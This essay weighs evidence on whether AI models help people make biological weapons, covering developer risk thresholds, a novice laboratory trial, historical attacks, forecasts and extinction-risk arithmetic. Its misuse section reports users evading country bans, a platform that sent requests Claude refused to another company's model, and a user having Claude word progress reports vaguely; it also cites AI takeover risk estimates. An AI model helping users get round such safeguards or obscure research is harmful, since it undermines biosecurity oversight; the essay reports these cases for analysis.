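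OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is "High". A High model, by OpenAI's definition as quoted on the technology news site BGR, could give novices with some basic training real help with making a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first applied the rating to ChatGPT agent in 2025, but wrote then that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. It then treated the thinking version of GPT-5 as High too. GPT-5 was one of the models Active Site's volunteers could use, but only for the last two weeks.

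Anthropic likewise says that it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, and that it "conservatively" treats the model as though it does. A CB-1 or High rating therefore means that the developer can no longer rule out serious help to novices. Newspapers and campaigners who report such a rating as a finding that novices can now make weapons are mistaking a precaution for a result. Sceptics who dismiss the ratings because Active Site found no significant effect are also mistaken, since the trial couldn't rule out a doubling.

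In April 2026 the higher threshold still covered any model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams, wording that Anthropic conceded was too broad if read literally. By June the company had revised the threshold to cover only models that can replace the scarce specialists whose absence is the main barrier to developing new weapons.

That month Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the revised threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". That sounds very much like significant help under the April wording. The revised threshold is clearer, and Anthropic added new biological safeguards to the public version of the model, so it didn't use the change to avoid precautions. But the verdict was "not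 crossed" in both April and June, so somebody comparing only the verdicts would miss how much the company's assessment had changed.

The strongest evidence for that assessment came from a defensive exercise in which pairs of one biologist and one language-model expert designed ways to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist outperformed every pair with one. The pairs took 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but there was no group without AI to test that estimate. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the pairs with a specialist did slightly better, although the pair rated best for innovation again had no specialist. With only five or six pairs, either result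 could be luck. Together they suggest that, in a paper exercise, a good biologist with a strong model can come close to a specialist in a neighbouring field.

Both companies give their latest models the same ratings as before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both of its November models High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI rates the same two models Critical, one level higher, for cybersecurity.

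Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and judged that it, too, was below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed it. He describes borderline decisions as "a function of vibes" and doubts that the method would catch a sudden change in advance. The complaint is reasonable. Anthropic had set a numerical threshold for the protocol trial, but judging whether a model can replace a world-class specialist requires weighing experts' ratings against each other, and two sensible people could reach different verdicts from the same exercise.

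### How far behind the trials are

As of December 2026, the best laboratory evidence about novices is well over a year old. Active Site's volunteers finished work on 22 August 2025, and nearly all the models they used had come out before July. Companies release a new model every few months, and the newest public ones now include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November. Anthropic's protocol trial with biologists is more recent, but Anthropic has released several Claude models since Mythos Preview.

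Developers fill the gap largely with tests of the model alone, which are quicker and cheaper than trials with people. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, experts average 22 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent. A leading model had already outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the same test by early 2025, before Active Site's volunteers began their laboratory work. Models that beat virologists at answering questions about laboratory problems did not enable novices to solve those problems, and a higher score on the test can't show whether that has changed.

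Some of the tests also no longer distinguish between models. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, lower than the earlier Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn marks. The company plans to retire another test because a design that scores well may not work in real life.

OpenAI has been trying harder tests. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical capabilities at length, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three evaluations that Turner hadn't seen before. In the first, the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments. In the second, it tries to invent new methods for computational biology. In the third, designed by the company Sequitur Research, it tries to carry out simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms. The third comes closest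 to testing the weakness that Active Site found, because a model that could direct automated equipment would rely less on a novice's manual skill. But a simulation leaves out most of what goes wrong in a real laboratory, and all three evaluations test the model without a human user.

Outside testing suggests that the newest models are not dramatically better at biology than their immediate predecessors. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with "mixed changes" from earlier ones and no distinct step change. Mowshowitz reads the results for Mythos 5.2 as a modest improvement all round. In one of Anthropic's exercises with that model, most participants said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without it, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But a series of modest improvements can add up to a large one,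 so comparisons with a model's immediate predecessor are a poor measure of progress since mid-2025.

Because of the lag, Active Site's estimate is probably too low for current models, though by how much is unknown. The models' wrong answers about DNA were a large part of the trouble in 2025, and better models and specialised tools can reduce such errors. Hong and colleagues make the same point and warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Working cleanly for days on end is still difficult, even though chatbots know more.

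Another reason the trials may overstate the risk is that Active Site and Anthropic both removed safeguards to find out what the models could do, and ordinary users don't get those versions. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, the public gets Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. SecureBio found that versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with full safeguards refused every request in one test of dangerous behaviour. Uplift without safeguards is the right measure for a stolen model or one with published weights, but it is closer to an upper limit for someone using a public chatbot.

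### What a decisive trial would look like

The most useful next trial would test trained biologists in a laboratory, because nobody has done that yet. Researchers could recruit novices, biology graduates and experienced laboratory scientists, and randomly assign half of each group to use a current model without safeguards. Experienced scientists might finish the task with or without AI, so for them researchers could register a different outcome, either how long they took or whether they could complete work outside their speciality.

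A trial that could reliably detect a doubling in success rates would need more people than Active Site's, or an easier task. If 6.6 percent of novices can finish with the internet alone, the standard formula gives about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a model that doubles that rate. That is roughly four times as many as Active Site had. If more time or an easier task let 30 percent of the internet group finish, about 40 people in each group would be enough. Pilot studies to find a task of the right difficulty would cost much less than recruiting hundreds of extra volunteers.

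The task should run as one continuous project, because joining the steps is part of what makes real laboratory work hard. It should still be harmless, and the researchers should record each step to see where people fail and whether using the model changes that. A third group could have a human expert on call instead of an AI, along the lines Karnofsky suggested. If novices with an expert adviser also failed, they would need something other than better advice, and even a much better chatbot might not help them. If they succeeded, the result would indicate how dangerous a future model could become.

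Somebody other than the developers should run the trial. Active Site came close to this. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. The Forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. The trial should also be repeatable. Active Site published its results six months after the last session, and by then the models it had tested were old. A permanent laboratory that ran the same tasks with each new generation of models could show a trend, which a single trial cannot, however large.

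Hong and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how much uplift for novices would be meaningful. If a trial found that AI doubled the success rate from 7 to 14 percent, sceptics could cite the 86 percent who failed, while everyone else cited the doubling. To prevent this, people on both sides would need to say before the trial starts what result would change their minds.

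## Why biological attacks have been rare, and whether AI changes that

No trial can measure how many people want to attack with a pathogen, or what stops them, so researchers have to rely on the history of real attempts. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds few attempts at bioterrorism in those four decades, and only one successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen.

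### The attackers on record

In 1984, leaders of the Rajneeshee religious commune in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning at ten local restaurants. They hoped to keep enough voters at home for their own candidates to win a county election. Forty-five people went to hospital and nobody died. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) treats the case as a warning of what a small, highly motivated organisation can do with limited resources. But it is weak evidence about mass killing, because the leaders aimed only to make people ill for a short time.

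The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had larger aims and far more money. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive ever uncovered outside a government. The cult spent about six years and $10 million on it, and every biological attack it attempted failed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, later led a team that interviewed former members for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives several of his reasons for the failure. The chief biologist had trained in the wrong branch of microbiology for the work. Senior members exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. The police were "remarkably lax", but the cult panicked whenever they took an interest, and it shelved its weapons work several times.

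Aum succeeded with nerve gas instead. Its two attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 20 people by CNAS's count. Danzig concluded that chemical weapons were easier for terrorists because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas biology requires a "hands-on feel".

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. After an investigation with more than 10,000 interviews, the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army medical researcher, had planned and carried out the attack alone. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters* reports that Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. No court therefore tested the department's conclusion.

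If the investigators were right, a single professional carried out the only one of these biological attacks that killed anyone. A wealthy organisation wanted to kill thousands, but its biological attacks failed. The commune that made hundreds ill wasn't trying to kill. Three cases are too few to support a theory, but none of these attackers resembles the untrained person in many warnings about AI who causes a pandemic from home.

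### Four explanations of rarity

One explanation is that hardly anyone wants to carry out a biological attack. David Manheim told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit any. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, and almost none of them have attacked anyone with a pathogen. Even violent people may avoid biological weapons. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, draws on the scholar Michelle Bentley's work on the taboo against these weapons, which disgust people and can harm whoever uses them. The Soviet Union built a huge arsenal of them but never used it in war.

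Better advice from a chatbot changes little if nearly everyone who could be tempted to kill would still refuse to use a pathogen, but the rarity of the motive is less reassuring if AI gives many more people the ability. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 200,000 people capable of an attack would carry one out. If 200,000 people are capable, we should expect one attacker. If AI extends the ability to 20 million equally violent people, we should expect a hundred. The real rate among people who gain the ability through AI could be higher or lower.

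A second explanation is that few people have both the desire to carry out a biological attack and the knowledge to do it. Amodei relies on this explanation, which gives AI the largest effect because a good enough model would supply the knowledge that willing attackers lack. Aum offers some support for it. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult, so it had plenty of motive and might have made use of better advice. But Aum had scientists among its members and still failed, so determination and some expertise weren't enough.

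A third explanation is that people can't learn the necessary skill from text. If so, a chatbot that mostly supplies text would have a modest effect, at least until it could watch people work and correct them, or direct machines that did the work. Active Site's trial, in which few novices finished the core laboratory tasks with or without AI, is consistent with this explanation.

The fourth reason is that organisations fail. A secret weapons programme needs people with different skills to cooperate and admit mistakes, but fear of discovery pushes them to share as little as possible. Aum's leaders lied to their guru about their progress, and governments have had similar trouble. AI could have an effect here that tests of biological knowledge would not measure. If one person could use AI systems in place of colleagues, fewer people would have to keep the secret and there would be no subordinates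 to flatter the leader, although chatbots sometimes flatter users too.

Something like this has already happened in computer crime. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report that contains Anthropic's biological cases, describes individuals running hacking campaigns that a year earlier would have required many skilled operators. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, but a case in the same report that involved hardware went less smoothly. A cell in Yemen used several copies of Claude, each with an assigned role, in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets, but it still had to build a rocket that worked. The cell test-fired one, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

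Nobody knows which explanation matters most. Steph Batalis told Transformer that cybersecurity researchers can study a huge number of successful and failed attacks, but that the handful of biological attacks makes it hard to tell whether the barrier is knowledge or something else. Several explanations could also be true at once. The obstacle is probably lack of motive for most virologists, lack of skill for most violent loners, and poor organisation for a cult with money and recruits. AI could therefore help one kind of attacker a lot and another hardly at all, so a warning about how much AI adds can't be judged right or wrong unless it specifies the attacker.

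### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The best-known case for the third and fourth explanations is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), which draws partly on interviews with people who had worked in the Soviet and American weapons programmes. She argues that making biological weapons has been slow, difficult and expensive, and that results have rarely matched the investment. In her account, the main obstacle was usually a lack of tacit knowledge and of the working conditions that let people build it up and pass it on, rather than a lack of equipment, materials or published science.

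Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her clearest example is a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that took five years to produce an anthrax weapon, even though the Russian institute that had designed it sent samples and extensive written instructions. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took years of further testing. She reasons that if state-backed professionals could not work from the instructions alone, an amateur with instructions from a chatbot is unlikely to do better.

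She also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a set of tips that a better tool could write down. Some of it is personal, and its owner may not be aware of it. Some belongs to a team, so no member has all of it and much of it is lost when the team breaks up. Even error-free instructions from a model would not supply this knowledge. The instructions may also contain errors, which a novice can't recognise without the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

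In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a scholarly discussion of the book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) praise its evidence. But the introduction notes that the Soviet Union, despite its inefficiency, ended up with hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. The need for tacit knowledge delayed its program but did not stop it. The introduction leaves open whether the book's argument will hold for newer methods such as gene editing, and how anyone would know.

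In October 2026, SecureBio, the nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, published a reply to this line of thought, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak et al., 2026). Jia, Bostock, Mak and their four colleagues have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. They say “tacit knowledge” covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. A beginner can pick up routine work in days or weeks by following instructions and practising, but expert judgement, such as working out why something has failed in a way nobody has documented, can take years. They argue that critics who put all these skills under one name make the barrier look higher than it is.

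Jia and colleagues agree that expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices, but argue that basic competence is not. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year, including teenagers, enter iGEM, an international competition in which teams engineer organisms. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures tolerate mistakes.

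These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people learned it in classrooms or teams, where they could ask for help. Abi Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that mentorship is what matters, because muscle memory and the senses guide delicate work in ways that text doesn't capture. An attacker working in secret would have to manage without a teacher, though some people do. Anders Breivik, the far-right terrorist who attacked Norway in 2011, acquired considerable technical skill with no real training, but in explosives rather than biology.

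The reply from Jia and colleagues also depends on the claim that the simplest route to causing harm requires only foundational skills. Outsiders can't easily check this, because proving it in public would mean describing the route. Readers have to take it partly on trust, as they do with many claims about biological weapons.

Active Site's results fit both accounts. Many novices learned to grow cells without AI, as Jia and colleagues would expect, but few finished the whole core sequence, which is closer to what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would predict. The two accounts also partly concern different projects. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes largely from governments that wanted arsenals, and a small group would not have to do everything an army does. Jia and colleagues consider a person producing a pathogen in a laboratory, which is only part of an attack. A small group might get further than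 the Soviet example suggests and still fail to complete an attack.

If basic skill was already a weak barrier before chatbots, then lack of skill can't be the main reason attacks have been so rare, and lack of motive is a more likely one. Biological attacks would then be more worrying in general, but AI would add less to the risk, at least for simple attacks. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that the barrier is high, a technology that removed it would greatly increase the risk, but she doesn't think AI removes it.

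Jia and colleagues leave the effect of AI to a later article. Jasper Götting, one of their colleagues at SecureBio, told Transformer that when a model outperformed most expert virologists on his team's troubleshooting test, he began to suspect that people call some knowledge "tacit" only because no human can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience. A model can hold that many, so if he is right, AI could supply a good deal of expert judgement, which both sides consider the harder part, and leave the manual work to the user. It could not supply the knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says nobody has put into words.

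Jason Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) takes a position between the two. Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses move between species, thinks AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks, so moderately skilled people can do work that used to be beyond them. In protein design, a related field, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. The higher success rate makes such work feasible for a small team. But Kaelber thinks current tools can't invent a virus from scratch, and that nobody can manufacture one without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain.

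Most of the tools Kaelber has in mind are specialised design tools, some of which AI agents can now operate. A team at RAND has been studying whether agents will reduce the expertise needed to make a weapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

### The five cases Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains the first public evidence from an AI company about real people using its models for worrying biology. In all five cases, the users got around the company's ban on use in certain countries. Anthropic describes them as working scientists but withheld their names, institutions and countries.

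In May, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more harmful. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was planned at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit material from the same line of research.

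The second user exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on how a dangerous animal virus adapts to new hosts. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the user had to rely on its weakest models, which the company judged to have given mostly clerical help. In the third case, no safeguard intervened when a customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory. The draft took about an hour and included the hypothesis and experimental design. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

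The last two users worked on toxins in state-supported programmes, mainly with the stated aim of finding medicines. One told Claude to describe some materials vaguely in official progress reports. The classifiers let most of this work through, as Anthropic intended. It had built them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge the motives of specialists doing original research.

The headline of Dustin Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, slightly overstates Anthropic's success. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but much of the work had already gone ahead, and some of it continued.

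It is disputed whether these were efforts to build weapons. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic does not make that claim. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone intended to turn the virus research into a weapon.

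Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was even more cautious. He told Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, her newsletter of 10 September, that nobody could tell from the cases how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens involved cause disease naturally somewhere in the world, so studying them is not suspicious. Militaries, including the American one, fund infectious disease research to protect their troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications, institution and funding, and whether the country had an active weapons programme.

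The secrecy is ambiguous too. Koblentz said that people may hide their identity because they are working on weapons, or because they are scientists who want the best available tool and live in a country where Anthropic won't sell it. A separate Anthropic search of 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" suggests that the innocent explanation is common. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

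Koblentz's caution seems right on this evidence, and Weber's description goes beyond it. But scientists can work for a weapons programme without knowing it. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The cases are consistent with either an innocent programme or a weapons programme, and neither Anthropic nor its critics have published the intelligence needed to tell which.

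Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases but pointed out, in remarks Gounder quotes, that its efforts were voluntary. His point holds whatever the scientists intended. No US policy requires companies to assess their models for biological risks to national security, and Gounder adds that no law required Anthropic to publish the report. This matters because a user blocked by one company's safeguards can try another company whose safeguards are weaker, as the platform that redirected refused requests shows.

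### What this means for an attacker at home or in a small laboratory

Anthropic's cases are better evidence about trained people than about amateurs. They show that scientists with laboratories and institutional support find AI useful enough to go to some trouble to use it, which fits the concern about "mid-tier actors" better than the concern about lone novices. But they don't show that no novices are trying. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and its 30-day search looked specifically at state institutions. Neither method was designed to find a disturbed person acting alone in a country where Claude is available. A count of blocked requests from untrained people would be more informative, though many of those requests would come from students, novelists and people who are just curious.

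The record of older cases is also incomplete. Much of what the public knows about Aum's biological work comes from members who talked years later, some of them in prison. Someone who tried alone, failed and told nobody would leave no trace. There have therefore probably been more attempts than the record shows. That would mean more people have wanted to carry out an attack than we know of, but also that succeeding is harder than the record suggests, since the unrecorded attempts failed.

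People have also had little time to attack with a capable model. Every attacker in the historical cases worked without one, and the models that first worried developers date from 2025. A year or two without an AI-assisted biological attack would be likely whether AI had added nothing or had made a very small annual risk several times larger.

This history is evidence against the claim that anyone who wants a biological weapon can easily make one. Aum failed to make an effective one despite strong motivation, millions of dollars and lax policing. The history is equally strong evidence against the claim that one person can't do serious harm, because investigators believe that Ivins carried out the anthrax attacks alone. But he was a professional with decades of access to things that a chatbot can't provide. For someone working at home, AI would have to make up for missing training, colleagues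 and equipment. So far, there is good evidence only that it helps with the part of the training that people can write down.

Danzig compared the threat from violent cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless but some are loaded, according to a CNAS (2011) announcement of his study. With so few cases, nobody can work out from history alone how many such groups are dangerous, or whether AI is making more of them dangerous. Any probability therefore has to rely on people's estimates.

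## How likely and how deadly: the forecasts compared

The largest study so far of what experts expect from AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist said 0.3 percent. At that rate, the world would see one such epidemic about every 330 years.

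Participants then said how each of thirteen possible language model capabilities would change their answer. Several raised the specialists' median to around 1.5 percent, or one epidemic every 67 years. One of these was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

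The figure of 1.5 percent is what the first group said it would estimate, so a speaker who presents it as the experts' current estimate is overstating the evidence. When the institute surveyed another panel of 77 experts and superforecasters some months after the o3 result, the median for 2028 was still 0.3 percent. The two panels may simply have differed, or people may overreact to a capability when asked to imagine it and react less when it arrives and nothing terrible follows.

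The specialists expected safeguards to greatly reduce the risk. They put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, but at 0.4 percent if developers also kept the weights of their leading models private and made the models' refusals hard to get around, and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. That is almost as low as their starting estimate, which is encouraging for anyone who warns about misuse in order to get such measures adopted. However, some developers publish the weights of capable models and would probably resist the change this forecast assumes.

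*There is minimal quality data on expert concern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the institute invited about 1,500 experts and only 46 finished. The institute had told them the survey would take 5 to 15 hours. People who spend that long on a survey may be more worried about the subject than their colleagues, or just more conscientious. The 0.3 percent figure comes from a few dozen volunteers, and nobody knows what biologists in general would say.

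### How well forecasters predicted the Active Site trial

The second panel also predicted the results of Active Site's trial with novices, and those predictions can already be checked, unlike forecasts for 2028. Before the results were in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists estimated how many participants would complete all three core laboratory tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median answers with the outcome.

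| | Internet only (percent completing) | With AI (percent completing) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists' forecast | 30 | 40 |
| All forecasters | 12 | 27 |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8 | 16 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no such effect. The virologists were furthest off, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. They expected three in ten to succeed with only the internet, perhaps because experts forget how hard a skill was to learn. They also expected a smaller proportional benefit from AI than the superforecasters did. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

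After learning the results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. This survey also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage, and it classed laboratory accidents as human-caused. The chance of a deliberate attack by a small group must therefore be lower than the headline figure, by an amount that can't be determined from the survey.

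The forecasters' estimates also varied widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, after the forecasters had seen the trial result and each other's forecasts.

Parry and colleagues also asked how a more alarming trial result would change these estimates. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median risk would rise to 0.7 percent. This fivefold improvement in the laboratory would only about double the risk, presumably because an attack also requires motive and other things. The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. They predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They may have overcorrected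 after guessing far too high the first time.

Forecasters have therefore erred in both directions. They predicted that a model would match virologists on a written test years later than one did, and they overestimated how much models would help novices.

### From probabilities to deaths

These surveys cover the likelihood of epidemics above a certain size, but not how many people would die. Luca Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI estimates both, but only for attacks by individuals and very small groups. Righetti put the probability that such an attack causes an epidemic at 0.15 percent a year. He thought it might rise to 1.0 percent if nobody added safeguards and future AI systems enabled many more people with science degrees to make a virus and plan an attack.

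In Righetti's model, the rise adds 12,000 *expected deaths* a year. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. In most years nobody would die, and in a very bad year a great many people would. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives the size of the epidemic that the two figures imply:

12,000 ÷ (0.0100 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million deaths

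Righetti's own estimate of deaths per epidemic is higher, at 2.5 million, with a 90 percent range from 100,000 to 10 million. The mismatch probably arises because he reports medians from many simulations, and multiplying medians doesn't always give the median of the product. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the same rise in probability would add about 21,000 expected deaths a year.

That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in everything else. Righetti's 90 percent range for the annual probability with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, and his range for expected deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower. The probability rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

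The same method gives the probability of extinction that would be equally bad, counting only people alive today. There are about 8.2 billion of them, so the calculation is:

12,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1 in 680,000 a year

Extinction would kill almost 6,000 times as many people as an epidemic with 1.4 million deaths, so it would match the extra epidemics in expected deaths even if it were almost 6,000 times less likely. Anyone who thinks AI is more likely than that to cause extinction in a given year should consider extinction the larger problem by this measure.

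A person can be very sceptical of extinction warnings and still put the annual risk of extinction above 1 in 680,000, the level that matches Righetti's estimate. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at nearer 10 percent than 1 percent. If the risk is 10 percent and only one takeover in a thousand would end in extinction, the annual risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000, or 68 times the matching level. Counting future generations, as Parfit did, makes the matching level much lower. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, it falls to about 1 in 800 billion.

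### What forecasters said about extinction in 2022

The best-known attempt to estimate both risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts, debated in teams and tried to persuade each other. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, currently at least 820 million people, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The figures below are medians from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* and Rose Hadshar's companion post on AI.

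| Event | Superforecasters (percent) | Specialists in that risk (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13 | 12 |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38 | 3 |

The two groups' forecasts for engineered pathogens differed about fourfold on catastrophe and a hundredfold on extinction. People with different views of the world can roughly agree on the risk of a very bad pandemic and still disagree sharply about whether one could kill everyone, which is some support for warning about the survivable disaster first. But only seven biorisk specialists answered the final survey, and more than half of the 14 who started were graduate students. The institute had also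 recruited partly among people who already worked on existential risk.

The specialists' answers don't fit together very well either. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks that would kill over 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, yet they gave a 1 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the overall risk with the ways it could come about, or that they were thinking of other routes, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. If the second explanation is right, their apparent fear of bioterrorism is partly a fear of losing control of AI.

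On the superforecasters' figures, whether the risk of extinction from AI passes the 1-in-680,000 mark depends on the period. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, their 0.38 percent comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, well above the mark. Their figure for the years to 2030 comes to roughly 1 in 8 million a year, well below it. So someone who accepts the multiplication, trusts the superforecasters and cares only about this decade would still worry more about Righetti's lone attacker. The AI specialists' figures are above the mark in every period.

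Whether extinction or a smaller catastrophe accounts for more expected deaths among living people can depend on whose forecasts are used. The superforecasters thought an engineered pathogen was 80 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to kill everyone. Extinction would kill at most ten times as many people as a catastrophe of that size, so by their forecasts most of the expected deaths would come from pandemics that humanity survives. The specialists thought catastrophe was only three times as likely as extinction, so by theirs most would probably come from extinction.

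These forecasts are four years old, and participants stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters' low numbers for AI risk depended partly on their expectation that AI would develop slowly. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent, but at 1 percent if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. AI has since progressed much faster than they expected, so by their own reasoning the original figures are probably too low.

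### Why critics distrust the multiplication

Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill, so the estimate is only as reliable as the less reliable of those two numbers. For extinction, the death toll is 8.2 billion, so a small error in the probability produces a very large error in expected deaths. Nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 680,000 from one of 1 in 68 million by reasoning alone, but the choice between them changes expected deaths a hundredfold. An estimate of extinction risk can also stay wrong for decades.

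In the tournament, the 5th percentile of forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th was 37 percent, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Multiplying each by the world's population gives fewer than 8,000 expected deaths for the first and 3 billion for the second. Expected deaths therefore can't settle a dispute between forecasters who disagree about the probabilities.

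Pascal's mugging is a philosophical thought experiment about the extreme case. An unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a huge reward. The man is nearly sure that the mugger is lying. But however small a chance he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that, multiplied by that chance, it is worth more than the wallet. Most people take this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed, though they disagree about what the flaw is.

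The objection is strong against anyone who argues that even a 1-in-680,000 chance is enough to make extinction the top priority, and stronger still if they also count trillions of future lives. It is much weaker against someone who thinks the risk is several percent, as the AI specialists did, because people buy insurance and cancel flights over risks of that size. The dispute is then about whether several percent is a reasonable estimate, and multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake doesn't help answer that.

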